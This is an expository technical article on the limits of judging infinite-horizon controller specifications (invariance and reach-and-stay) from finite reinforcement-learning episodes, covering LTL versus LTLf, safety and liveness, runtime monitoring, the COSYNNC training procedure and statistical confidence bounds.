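# Verifying invariance and reach-and-stay specifications from finite episodes

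## Infinite specifications and finite episodes

An invariance specification requires a controlled system to remain in a safe set of states forever. A reach-and-stay specification requires it to enter a goal set and then remain there forever. When engineers train the controller by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator, most of the evidence about it comes from simulated runs of finite length.

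Gymnasium, a library of simulated environments, includes a standard exercise called *Inverted Pendulum*, in which a controller balances a pole hinged to a cart on a straight track. At each step, the controller receives the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each, then pushes the cart left or right with a force of at most 3 newtons. It earns one point for each step the pole stays upright, defined as leaning less than 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) from vertical. The episode ends if the pole leans further, or after 1,000 steps. A controller that keeps the pole upright for all 1,000 steps gets a full score, whether the pole is nearly still at the last step or leaning at 0.19 radians and gathering speed. The episode provides no observations after that step, so a full score doesn't show that the controller can keep the pole upright forever.

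The physics does not determine the 1,000-step limit. In a related problem, Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the limit was 200 steps in the original version and is 500 in the next, so a controller that drops the pole at step 300 gets a perfect score under the old limit but fails under the new one. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that such limits are often artificial and that some episodes would never end without them.

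### States, runs and episodes

The *state* of a system is the information that, together with the next input, determines what happens next or the probability of each outcome. For the cart and pole, it is the four numbers above. A *controller*, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is the rule that chooses each input based on the current state. Today it is often a neural network. The system and its controller together form the *closed loop*, in which the input changes the state and the new state determines the next input.

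If nothing stops it, the closed loop produces a *run*, an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. A *prefix* is the finite beginning of a run. An *episode* is one simulation of the closed loop that stops after at most N steps, where N is the *horizon*, so it shows only a prefix.

An episode can end because of an event in the system or because time runs out, and Gymnasium records which. In its *Basic Usage* guide, the flag "terminated" means that the pole fell too far, and "truncated" means that the time limit was reached. Theorists usually add a final state that the system can never leave, so that a run remains infinite even after a fall, with the pole still fallen at every later step.

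The choice of N is partly guesswork. *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers* (van der Velden, 2020), a master's thesis from Delft, trains controllers on episodes and then verifies them by other means. Van der Velden says the horizon should be long enough to meet the specification from every part of the state space where that is possible, but the required length depends heavily on the system and designers often do not know it beforehand.

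### Always, eventually and next

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is the usual language for requirements on infinite runs. Its formulas start from plain statements about a single state, such as *up* for "the pole is upright" or *goal* for "the state is in the goal set". Three operators then connect a statement to later steps:

- X *p* ("next") holds at step i if *p* holds at step i + 1.
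- F *p* ("eventually") holds at step i if *p* holds at step i or at some later step.
- G *p* ("always") holds at step i if *p* holds at step i and at every later step.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. In this logic the steps never run out, so "always" has no expiry date. (A variant called LTLf, which *Do It for HER* (2026) reviews as a way of specifying rewards, evaluates formulas on finite sequences instead, and there "always" reaches only to the last step.)

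The simplest case is invariance, written G *safe*. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write Cart-Pole this way, as G *up*. This simplifies the task slightly, since Gymnasium also ends an episode when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. The safe set therefore consists of the states with the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre.

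Operators can also be nested. Yang and colleagues specify Pendulum-Swing-Up, in which the controller must swing a hanging pendulum to the top and then balance it, as F G *up*, meaning that from some step on, the pendulum stays up. The order of the operators matters. A pendulum that falls and recovers forever satisfies G F *up*, because at every step an upright moment still lies ahead, but it violates F G *up* because it always falls again.

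### Two forms of reach-and-stay

The phrase "reach the goal and stay there" has two readings, and people who work on controllers use both.

In the *first-entry form*, the state enters the goal set and never leaves after its first entry. The formula is F *goal* and G(*goal* implies X *goal*). The first part requires the state to enter the goal set at some point, and the second requires that whenever the state is in the set, it is still there one step later, so it never leaves.

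The *eventual form*, written F G *goal*, requires the state to be in the goal set at every step from some point on, regardless of what happened earlier.

A run might enter the goal set at step 2, leave at step 4, return at step 5 and stay there forever.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the goal set | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *goal* implies X *goal* | holds | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds |
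| G *goal* | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds |

The single failure in the middle row, at step 3, violates the first-entry form. The eventual form is satisfied because G *goal* holds from step 5. Any run that satisfies the first-entry form also satisfies the eventual form, but this run shows that the converse is false. Such runs are quite ordinary. For example, a pendulum that swings up too fast passes through the upright position, tips over the far side, and comes to rest at the top on a later attempt. Whether that counts as success depends on the application. It is harmless in a swing-up exercise but could be unacceptable if leaving the goal set means undocking from a charging station.

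Work on formal proofs about controllers tends to use the eventual form. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, describe a software tool for such proofs and define reach-and-stay so that the state may enter and leave the final set several times, provided that at some point it enters and never leaves again. (Their "final set" is the goal set of the formulas above; they reserve "goal set" for a smaller region inside it, and once the state arrives in that region it must never again leave the final set.)

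Van der Velden's thesis contains both forms. His formal definition requires a time T after which the state is always in the set (the eventual form). His training procedure ends an episode as a failure as soon as the state leaves the set after entering it (the first-entry form). The run in the table would therefore satisfy his definition but fail his test. This may do little harm in training, since the stricter test trains the network towards behaviour that also satisfies the looser definition. But anyone reading a success rate from such a procedure needs to know which form it refers to.

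### Judging a controller and learning one

In reinforcement learning, the controller acts for an episode, a rule turns what happened into a number, the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that higher rewards become more likely. In van der Velden's simplest version, the network gives each possible input a probability in each state. After an episode that passes the finite test, the algorithm raises the probability of every input the network chose, and after any other episode it lowers those probabilities. For invariance, an episode passes if it lasts until the horizon with every state in the safe set. Van der Velden concludes that, because the episodes are finite and the specifications are infinite, "a likelihood of adhering to the specification is the best result" that such episodes can give for invariance and reach-and-stay.

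Defining that likelihood requires a model of chance. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions (the inputs), a starting state and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. Once a controller fixes how to act in each state, the result is a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The probability of a prefix is then a product of one-step probabilities. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, recall the standard result that these prefix probabilities extend in exactly one way to sets of infinite runs. The *satisfaction probability*, which is the probability that an infinite run of the closed loop meets the specification, is therefore well defined. Much of the theory assumes finitely many states, but the cart and pole have infinitely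 many because their positions and speeds are continuous.

Judging a controller and learning one are different tasks. *Judging* means finding the satisfaction probability of one fixed controller, or determining whether every run satisfies the specification. *Learning* means searching among all controllers for one whose satisfaction probability is at or near the highest possible. Success at one task does not imply success at the other. For example, the best controller for a badly built machine may still fail in four runs out of ten, and a controller written by hand may be provably safe.

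*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that illustrates both tasks. In the starting state, the controller has two actions, named here *gamble* and *wait*. Gambling leads with equal probability to the goal or to a dead end, and the system cannot leave either. Waiting leads to a third state, from which the system moves to the goal with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise stays put. Because the system cannot leave the goal, reaching it is the same as reaching it and staying, in either form.

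The two controllers are easy to compare when one knows the probabilities. The gambler's satisfaction probability is 0.5. The waiter's is 1, because a move that has the same positive chance at every step eventually happens with probability 1. One run, in which the system waits forever, violates the specification but has probability zero, so a satisfaction probability of 1 is slightly weaker than a guarantee that every run satisfies the specification. A learner should therefore choose to wait.

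Suppose the learner sees only episodes of 500 steps and ε is 0.001. The waiter has 499 chances to move in each episode, so it reaches the goal in about 39 per cent of episodes (1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁹ ≈ 0.39). The gambler reaches it in about 50 per cent. A learner that compares controllers by their share of successful episodes will pick the gambler, and more episodes of the same length will only strengthen the evidence for that choice. Its estimates are accurate for 500 steps, but it has picked the wrong controller for the infinite specification.

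The horizon also affects how trained controllers behave. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose reward grows with the distance it covers. When they trained for the best total reward over 300 steps, the robot generally learned to throw itself forward near the end, in a "photo finish", and would have fallen had the simulation continued. They then used episodes of only 200 steps, but changed the learning rule to treat the time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward still to come. That controller hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Short episodes can therefore be enough to learn a lasting behaviour, but the million-step test of the finished controller still covers only a longer prefix of an infinite run.

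Van der Velden's procedure alternates between two separate routines. One trains the network on episodes, and the other analyses a finite model of the closed loop to find the states from which the specification holds. Others have responded differently to the gap between finite episodes and infinite runs. Yang and colleagues proved that, for any specification that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps, no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal controller in every environment after a bounded number of samples. Palasamudram and colleagues stress that such guarantees become possible again with the right knowledge of the system, such as its smallest nonzero transition probability. According to Jothimurugan and colleagues, a requirement that covers a fixed number of steps is often sufficient in practice, and guarantees exist for such requirements. Other work keeps the infinite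 requirement and trains on numerical rewards whose optimal controller becomes optimal for the specification as a parameter approaches its limit. Edwards and colleagues prove the property from a mathematical model. They find a function of the state and use a solver to check, over the whole region of interest, that it meets conditions which imply the property for every run.

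## What one episode can refute and confirm

An episode shows only a prefix of an infinite run, and many infinite runs begin with the same prefix. The prefix *confirms* a specification if all of these runs satisfy it, and *refutes* it if all of them violate it. Otherwise, at least one of the runs satisfies the specification and at least one violates it, so the episode is inconclusive.

The continuations here include every sequence of states, even those the system could never produce. The argument therefore depends only on the formula and holds for any system. Someone who knows more about the system can rule out some continuations. In the example of gambling and waiting, the system could not leave the goal, so an episode that reached the goal also showed that the run would stay there. Similarly, a deterministic closed loop that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same cycle forever.

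### Four specifications

*Reachability*, written F *goal*, requires the state to enter the goal set at least once. A finite episode can confirm this but cannot refute it. Once the state has entered the goal set, nothing later can change the result. If the state has not entered it by the end of the episode, it might still do so later, however long the episode was.

Conversely, one episode can refute invariance but cannot confirm it. A single state outside the safe set refutes G *safe*. If every state so far is safe, the run might stay in the safe set forever or leave it at the next step. For example, a controller with a full score on *Inverted Pendulum* has kept the pole upright for 1,000 steps, but the pole might still fall later.

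An episode can refute the first-entry form of reach-and-stay only if the state enters the goal set and then leaves, because no later return can undo the departure. If the state has not yet entered, the episode neither refutes nor confirms the specification, since the state might enter at the next step and stay forever, or might never enter. The same is true if the state has entered and is still there, since it might stay or leave.

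A finite episode can neither confirm nor refute the eventual form, F G *goal*. After any prefix, even one spent entirely inside or entirely outside the goal set, the run satisfies the formula if every later state is in the goal set and violates it if every later state is outside.

| Specification | Formula | Can a prefix confirm it? | Can a prefix refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | F *goal* | yes, once the state enters the goal set | no |
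| Invariance | G *safe* | no | yes, once the state leaves the safe set |
| Reach-and-stay, first-entry form | F *goal* and G(*goal* implies X *goal*) | no | yes, once the state leaves the goal set after entering it |
| Reach-and-stay, eventual form | F G *goal* | no | no |

Each verdict applies to a single run, but a controller in a stochastic system can produce many different runs. One refuted run disproves the claim that every run satisfies the specification. If the system has finitely many states, it also shows that the satisfaction probability is below 1, because the observed prefix has positive probability and every run that begins with it fails. By the same reasoning, one confirmed run shows that the satisfaction probability is above 0, but neither result shows how far the probability is from 0 or 1.

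### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists call this asymmetry the difference between *safety* and *liveness*, notions Leslie Lamport first described in 1977 in work on multiprocess programs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two processes entering a critical section at the same time, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a program finishing.

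Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave both notions definitions in terms of prefixes. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. The bad thing must therefore happen at an identifiable point, and nothing can remedy it afterwards. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix, whatever it contains, has some continuation that satisfies it. (A footnote to this definition quotes Cicero: "While there's life there's hope.")

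Invariance is a safety property and reachability is a liveness property. The eventual form, F G *goal*, is also a liveness property, since the state can always enter the goal set later and stay. Its negation, that the state is outside the goal set infinitely often, is a liveness property too. No prefix can refute a liveness property or confirm a property whose negation is a liveness property, so the last row of the table has two "no" entries.

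The first-entry form is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of one of each, and their proof shows how to find the two parts. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains the original. It consists of every run whose prefixes can all be extended to runs that satisfy the original. For the first-entry form, these are the runs that never leave the goal set after entering it, including runs that never enter, so the safety part is G(*goal* implies X *goal*). The liveness part consists of every run except those that satisfy the safety part but violate the original property. For the first-entry form, these exceptions are the runs that never enter the goal set, so the liveness part is F *goal*.

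The recipe thus yields the formula's safety half and its liveness half. An episode can refute the safety half or confirm the liveness half. It cannot confirm the whole specification, because no prefix can confirm the safety half.

Yang and colleagues use a finer classification, published by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli in 1987, with seven classes of formulas. In the most restricted class, *finitary*, each formula has a number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it, as with "*up* holds for two steps". In the *guarantee* class, which contains F *goal*, every run that satisfies the formula has a finite prefix that confirms it. In the *safety* class, which contains G *safe*, every run that violates the formula has a finite prefix that refutes it. A formula in both the guarantee and safety classes is finitary.

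The first-entry form combines a guarantee formula with a safety formula, so it belongs to a wider class called *obligation*. F G *goal* is outside that class but belongs to a still wider one, *persistence*. A horizon long enough for every episode to end with a definite answer exists only for finitary formulas.

### Verdicts while a system runs

In *runtime verification*, a monitor checks a system's behaviour against a formula while the system runs. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Monitoring of real-time properties* that the standard models of linear temporal logic are infinite traces, but a monitor has only finite behaviour to check. Someone who judges a controller from episodes has the same problem. To address it, they use three truth values, both in that paper and in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. The verdict is *true* if every continuation of the observed behaviour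 satisfies the formula, *false* if every continuation violates it, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

The run from the earlier example enters the goal set at step 2, leaves at step 4, returns at step 5 and stays forever. A monitor for F *goal* reports "inconclusive" at steps 0 and 1 and "true" from step 2 on. A monitor for the first-entry form reports "inconclusive" through step 3 and "false" from step 4 on. A monitor for F G *goal* reports "inconclusive" at every step, although the run satisfies the formula.

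A monitor is therefore useless for some formulas. A formula is *monitorable* if, after every prefix, some further finite sequence of states would lead to a verdict of true or false, a definition that goes back to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks. Reachability is monitorable because the state could always enter the goal set next. Invariance is monitorable because the state could always leave the safe set, and the first-entry form is monitorable because the state could always enter the goal set and then leave it. F G *goal* is not monitorable because no finite sequence of states leads to a verdict.

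Monitorability requires only that a verdict remain possible. For invariance, the only possible verdict is "false", so a monitor will report "inconclusive" forever if the controller is perfect. If the controller is poor, the monitor will report the same thing until the controller fails.

### Reading the formula on a finite trace

LTLf, the finite-trace version of the logic, avoids inconclusive verdicts by evaluating the formula as though nothing came after the episode. If the last step is N, then G *p* holds at step i when *p* holds at every step from i to N, and F *p* holds at step i when *p* holds at some step from i to N. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses LTLf to study trained controllers because its episodes end at a fixed horizon.

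LTLf evaluates every formula as true or false on every episode. Where a three-valued monitor would return "inconclusive", LTLf makes G *safe* true because every state so far is safe, and makes F *goal* false because the state has not reached the goal. In these two formulas, "forever" becomes "until step N" and "eventually" becomes "by step N".

The meaning of nested operators changes much more. On a finite trace ending at step N, F G *goal* holds if the state is in the goal set at every step from some step j to N. The state must therefore be in the goal set at step N, and that is also enough, because j can equal N. So F G *goal* means only that *goal* holds at the last step.

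G F *goal* requires that, for every step i, the state is in the goal set at step i or later. No step follows step N, so *goal* must hold at N itself. That also satisfies the requirement for every earlier i, so this formula, too, means only that *goal* holds at the last step.

On infinite runs the two formulas differ, and the pendulum that falls and recovers forever satisfies only one of them. On a finite trace it satisfies both or neither, depending on where it is at step N, so adding a few steps to the horizon can change the result. If N is 1,000, a pendulum that balances from step 100 to step 999 and tips over at step 1,000 satisfies neither formula, while one that is only passing through the upright position at step 1,000 satisfies both.

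In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out that LTLf is less expressive than it might seem. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) uses an equivalence from their work in an example about reviewers of submitted papers. On finite traces, the example's formula means that each reviewer eventually reaches a "deadline", the last point of the trace, when all the submissions they review are evaluated.

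The operator X causes a different problem, because the last step has no next step. In Bacchiani's version of the logic, X *p* is always false at the last step, so no finite trace can satisfy the first-entry form. Once the state is in the goal set, G(*goal* implies X *goal*) requires it to be there at every later step up to N, and the formula then fails at step N because X *goal* is false. The usual remedy is a *weak next* operator, which is always true at the last step. With it, the first-entry formula means that the state enters the goal set by step N and stays there until the episode ends.

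Bacchiani also warns that an implication can hold simply because its condition never arises. This can happen with the second half of the first-entry form, G(*goal* implies X *goal*). A controller that always keeps the state away from the goal set satisfies that half and violates only F *goal*.

LTLf is the right logic for a task that ends at step N, but problems arise when an episode stands in for something longer. Alpern and Schneider represent a terminating execution as an infinite one by repeating its final state. If we did the same with an episode cut off by a time limit, F G *goal* would again hold exactly when *goal* holds at the last step. Repeating the final state is accurate for a finished program, which stays in that state, but not for a pendulum that is still swinging when the simulation stops.

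### How COSYNNC trains a controller

A learning algorithm has to make some inputs more likely and others less likely, so it can do little with the verdict "inconclusive". For example, the training routine in van der Velden's thesis, part of a program called COSYNNC, counts inconclusive episodes as passes or failures.

At the start of an episode, COSYNNC picks a starting state from a chosen set. It rounds the state to a grid point, scales each coordinate to between 0 and 1, and feeds the result to the neural network. In the simplest design, the network outputs a probability for each possible system input. COSYNNC draws an input at random according to these probabilities, simulates the system for one sampling period, and repeats the process from the new state. The random draw lets the controller try inputs to which the network currently assigns low probability.

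Every episode ends when it reaches the horizon N or when the state leaves the bounded region that the grid covers. Each specification also adds its own rule for ending an episode.

| Specification | The episode ends early when the state | The episode passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | enters the goal set | its final state is in the goal set |
| Invariance | leaves the safe set | it reaches the horizon and every state was safe |
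| Reach-and-stay | leaves the goal set after entering it | it reaches the horizon and the state has stayed in the goal set since entering |

The early endings in the middle column match the points at which a three-valued monitor would reach a verdict, if reach-and-stay is taken in its first-entry form. For example, van der Velden notes that the rest of a reachability episode is irrelevant once the state has entered the goal set.

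At the horizon, COSYNNC counts a reachability run that has not reached the goal set as a failure and an invariance run that has not left the safe set as a success. For reach-and-stay, the result depends on whether the state is in the goal set at that point. LTLf with the weak next operator gives the same results.

Passing a reachability check therefore establishes the specification for that run, but passing an invariance or reach-and-stay check does not. For this reason, van der Velden concludes that episodes give at best a likelihood for those two specifications, though this fits passes better than failures. A state outside the safe set refutes invariance with certainty. A departure from the goal set likewise refutes the first-entry form of reach-and-stay, but it does not settle the eventual form in the thesis's formal definition.

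After the episode, COSYNNC goes through every pair of a state and the input chosen in it, and gives each possible input a label. If the episode passed, the chosen input gets the label 1 and all others get 0. If it failed, the chosen input gets 0 and all others get 1. The algorithm then adds up a loss over the episode,

L = − Σₜ Σⱼ ℓₜⱼ log pₜⱼ,

where ℓₜⱼ is the label of input j at step t and pₜⱼ is the probability that the network gave it. Finally, it changes the network's weights by a small step in the direction that reduces L.

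After a pass, the loss for each state falls as the probability of the chosen input rises towards 1. After a failure, the loss is lowest when the chosen input has probability 0 and all the others are equally likely. With nine possible inputs, each of the other eight would have probability 1/8. Training on a failure therefore makes the network less likely to repeat the inputs it chose, but provides no information about which alternatives would have been better.

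The algorithm treats all pairs in an episode alike. If a controller makes nineteen good choices and one that makes the episode fail, all twenty become less likely. Van der Velden acknowledges this difficulty, known as the *credit assignment problem*, and suggests that a more refined algorithm could weight each pair by its contribution to the result. The problem also affects invariance episodes that pass, because the last few inputs become more likely even if they have put the system on course to leave the safe set just after the horizon.

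The thesis's invariance example shows how easily this can happen. The system has two state variables and is unstable without control. The controller must keep the state in a safe set, where both variables are between −2.505 and 2.505. An episode lasts 25 steps of 0.025 seconds, or 0.625 seconds. Suppose that the state starts at (0.1, 0) and the controller always chooses zero for both inputs, which is one of its nine options. Solving the system's equations gives a state of about (1.65, 2.10) at step 25, so the episode passes. At step 27 the second variable reaches about 2.69, which is outside the safe set, but the passed episode alone gives no sign of this. COSYNNC would therefore make the zero inputs more likely in every state along the way. Episodes that start further from the origin would leave the safe set within 25 steps and make those inputs less likely, so training as a whole can still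 succeed.

A reach-and-stay episode can pass on even less evidence. If the state first enters the goal set at step N, when the episode ends, the episode passes because of that single state. A pendulum that swings through the upright position at full speed at that step gets the same result as one that has balanced for most of the episode, and COSYNNC then makes every input that produced the swing more likely. Requiring the state to spend, say, the last 100 steps in the goal set would reject the fast swing, but a pendulum that balanced for those 100 steps might still fall at the next one.

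It is unclear how often late arrivals pass in practice, because none of the thesis's four worked examples concerns reach-and-stay. Three concern reachability and one concerns invariance. Late arrivals that pass affect what the network learns, but not the final guarantee, which comes from COSYNNC's separate analysis of a model of the closed loop.

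## What a likelihood estimated from episodes measures

The "likelihood" that van der Velden hopes to estimate from episodes could be any of at least four quantities, and their values can differ widely for the same controller.

Suppose that at each step, a closed-loop system has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe set. Someone who does not know this runs 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each and sees no exit.

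| Quantity | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate at horizon N | the share of episodes that pass the finite test | 1,000 out of 1,000 |
| Satisfaction probability | the probability that an infinite run meets the specification | 0 |
| Statistical confidence | how rarely such good results would occur if a claim about the failure rate were false | 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of such episodes fail |
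| Posterior probability | how strongly the observer should believe that the controller is correct, given earlier beliefs and the episodes | 0.73, if the observer began with equal belief in "no risk" and "one in a million" |

The satisfaction probability is a fact about the closed loop, whether or not anyone has tested it. Confidence and posterior probability depend on how much testing the observer has done. (Statisticians use "likelihood" in yet another sense, for the probability of the observed data under a given hypothesis.)

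### What a reward for passing maximises

Suppose a learning algorithm gives a reward R of 1 for an episode that passes the finite test and 0 for one that fails. If an episode of N steps passes with probability p_N, the expected reward is

E[R] = 1 × p_N + 0 × (1 − p_N) = p_N.

An algorithm that maximises the expected reward therefore maximises the N-step pass probability. Sometimes this is the aim. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) trains controllers to maximise the probability of satisfying requirements that already contain a time limit T, such as "always, until T". The pass probability equals the satisfaction probability if the episodes last long enough to decide the requirement, but the two can differ when N is only the step at which the simulation stops.

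For example, let the safe set be the numbers from −1 to 1, and let the state start at 0 and drift upwards by 0.0009 per step under the first controller. After 1,000 steps the state is at 0.9, so every 1,000-step episode passes. At step 1,112 it reaches 1.0008 and leaves the safe set. A second controller chooses the same inputs in every state up to 0.9 but pushes the state back whenever it is above 0.9, so the state never leaves. The satisfaction probabilities of the two controllers are 0 and 1, but in a 1,000-step episode from 0 they produce the same states, inputs and reward.

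If two controllers give every N-step prefix the same probability, they also give every possible set of training data the same probability. No learning rule that uses only those data can distinguish the controllers, however many episodes of this kind are added. This applies to COSYNNC's rule too, although its loss is not exactly the expected reward.

A finer reward helps only in part. Jones and colleagues also train on a "robustness degree", which for an "always" requirement is the smallest margin by which the state meets the condition during the episode. The drifting controller would score about 0.1 and a controller that holds the state at 0 would score 1, so training would favour the one that holds still. But the controller that drifts to 0.9 and then turns back would also score about 0.1, the same as the one that leaves. (A discounted reward, which gives later steps less weight, has a different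 expectation again.)

### Which starting states and which inputs

The pass probability also depends on the distribution of starting conditions. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) defines a trained controller's failure probability as an average over that distribution and over the randomness in the controller and its environment.

In the drift example, all episodes that start at 0 pass. If the starting states are spread evenly from −1 to 1, only those at 0.1 or below remain safe for 1,000 steps, and the pass probability drops to 55 per cent. The same controller has a satisfaction probability of 0 in both cases. Spreading the starting states can therefore reveal a failure that episodes from a single starting state are too short to show. It can also make the estimate too pessimistic if many of the added states never occur in use.

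COSYNNC may change the set of starting states during training. Van der Velden's options include all states, a single state, a region that grows outwards from the goal set, and only the states from which the latest verification could not establish the specification. When training switches to the last option, the pass rate will probably fall even if the controller has not become worse.

The estimate also depends on how the controller chooses its inputs. COSYNNC samples inputs at random in training, but in verification it always takes the most probable input, which is known as acting *greedily*. These are two different controllers, and either can be better. Suppose the network gives the right input a probability of 0.9 at each of 25 steps, and a single wrong input makes the episode fail. The sampled controller passes in about 7 per cent of episodes (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07), while the greedy one always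 passes. Now suppose the result depends on a single decision, and the network gives 0.4 to an input that fails and 0.3 to each of two inputs that succeed. The sampled controller then passes in 60 per cent of episodes, while the greedy one always fails.

Uesato and colleagues note that many training methods add further randomness to make the controller explore. The controller also changes during training, so a pass rate collected then mixes the results of many controllers. To estimate the pass probability of the finished controller, a tester has to freeze it, run it as it will run in use, and start it from the states it will meet there.

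### How the pass probability bounds the satisfaction probability

For invariance, p_N is the probability that the states s₀ to s_N are all safe. Every run that is safe through step N + 1 is also safe through step N, so p_N cannot increase as the horizon N grows.

A run that is safe forever is safe through step N, so the satisfaction probability is at most p_N for every N. The difference between the two is the probability that a run first leaves the safe set after step N. This difference goes to zero as N grows, because a run that violates G *safe* leaves at some finite step, and every sufficiently long horizon includes that step.

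This upper bound is informative when it is low. If p_N is 0.6, at least 40 per cent of infinite runs violate the specification. A high value rules out very little. In the drift example, the bound is 1 and the true value is 0. For reachability, p_N is a lower bound instead, because a longer horizon only gives the state more time to arrive, as in the earlier example of the controller that waits.

Reach-and-stay combines reachability and invariance, and its pass probability is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability that the specification holds. In the usual test, an episode passes if the state has entered the goal set and has not left it by step N, where N might be 1,000.

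- With a late arrival, every run enters the goal set at step 1,200 and stays forever. The pass probability is 0 and the satisfaction probability is 1.
- With a late departure, every run enters at step 10, leaves at step 1,112 and never returns. The pass probability is 1 and the satisfaction probability is 0.

Both examples apply to the first-entry form and the eventual form. The pass probability can also rise and then fall as the horizon grows. If every run enters at step 300 and leaves for good at step 1,112, the pass probability is 0 for a horizon of 200, 1 for a horizon of 1,000 and 0 again for a horizon of 2,000. The two errors can also cancel. If half of the runs arrive after the horizon and stay, and the other half arrive in time but leave after the horizon, the pass probability and the satisfaction probability are both 0.5, although no run that passes the test satisfies the specification.

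For the first-entry form, a tester can get an upper bound by counting the two kinds of failure separately. Suppose that out of 1,000 episodes, 700 enter the goal set and stay until the episode ends, 200 end before entering, and 100 enter and then leave. The pass rate is 0.7. The 100 departures are permanent violations, so the satisfaction probability is at most about 0.9, allowing for sampling error. It could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, because any of the 700 might later leave and any of the 200 might later enter and stay. The 0.9 bound does not apply to the eventual form, since the state may return after a departure.

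As the horizon grows without limit, this test's pass probability approaches the satisfaction probability of the first-entry form, because each run's result eventually stops changing. But the episodes alone are not enough to determine how long the horizon must be for the two probabilities to be close.

### What an unbroken series of passes supports

So far p_N has been an exact probability, but a tester has to estimate it from a sample of episodes. If no episode in the sample fails, the observed failure rate is zero, though the true rate is usually higher.

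Let q = 1 − p_N be the probability that one episode fails. If the episodes are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives a value very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The *rule of three* therefore gives 3/n as an upper 95 per cent confidence bound on q after n episodes without a failure, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 episodes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes the rule from Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" and warns against treating an operation as safe just because no patient in a series has yet come to harm.

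*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains what such a confidence level means. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. This differs from a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below the bound, which requires a prior belief about the failure rate to calculate.

The bound also applies only to the test that the tester ran, because q is the probability of failing within N steps from the starting states used. The drifting controller passes all of its 1,000 episodes, and the tester can correctly say, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.3 per cent of 1,000-step episodes fail. The true share is zero, yet every run that continues to step 1,112 fails. A million episodes of the same length would lower the bound to 3 in a million but still would not detect these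 later failures.

Even within the horizon, detecting rare failures takes many test episodes. Uesato and colleagues trained controllers to keep a simulated humanoid standing, using about 300,000 episodes for each. Of the five controllers they tested, the median one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A controller with that failure rate has about a 99 per cent chance of completing 1,000 test episodes without a fall. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall. When the team compared 50 controllers saved at different points in training, 36 had not failed by the end of ordinary random testing, so the team could not rank those 36 from the results.

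Their remedy was to use weaker controllers, saved earlier in training, to learn which starting conditions are dangerous. They then tested those conditions more often and weighted the results to correct for the selection. For the humanoid, estimating the failure probability q to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes with this method, instead of about 510,000. However, q is still the probability of failure within a finite episode.

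The same limit applies to formal tests. In *statistical model checking*, a tester simulates a system many times to decide whether it satisfies a property with at least some chosen probability. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes the basic method. Each simulation counts as 1 if it satisfies the property and 0 if it does not, so the property must generally be one that a finite run can decide. The tester limits the probability of each of the two wrong answers and sets a small range around the threshold within which either answer is acceptable. Without that range, the tester cannot keep both error probabilities low, so the method is a poor way to tell a pass probability of exactly 1 from one very close to it.

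These calculations assume independent episodes. A simulator that draws fresh random numbers for each episode meets this condition, but a series of tests on a physical machine may not, for example if they all take place on the same warm afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models such cases by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous test failed. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that confidence based on independence can become very optimistic as successful tests accumulate. Once an assessor allows for doubt about independence, further successes can eventually lower confidence in a bound, presumably because tests that merely repeat one another would also be likely to produce an unbroken record.

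Cheap computing has made very long series of simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their article from about twenty years earlier. But they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether one can trust the test set-up and the program that checks the results.

### Predictions beyond the horizon

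Extending an estimate beyond N steps requires an assumption about the later steps. The usual assumption is constant risk, meaning the state leaves the safe set with the same probability r at every step, whatever has happened before. The probability of staying safe for M steps is then (1 − r)ᴹ, for any M.

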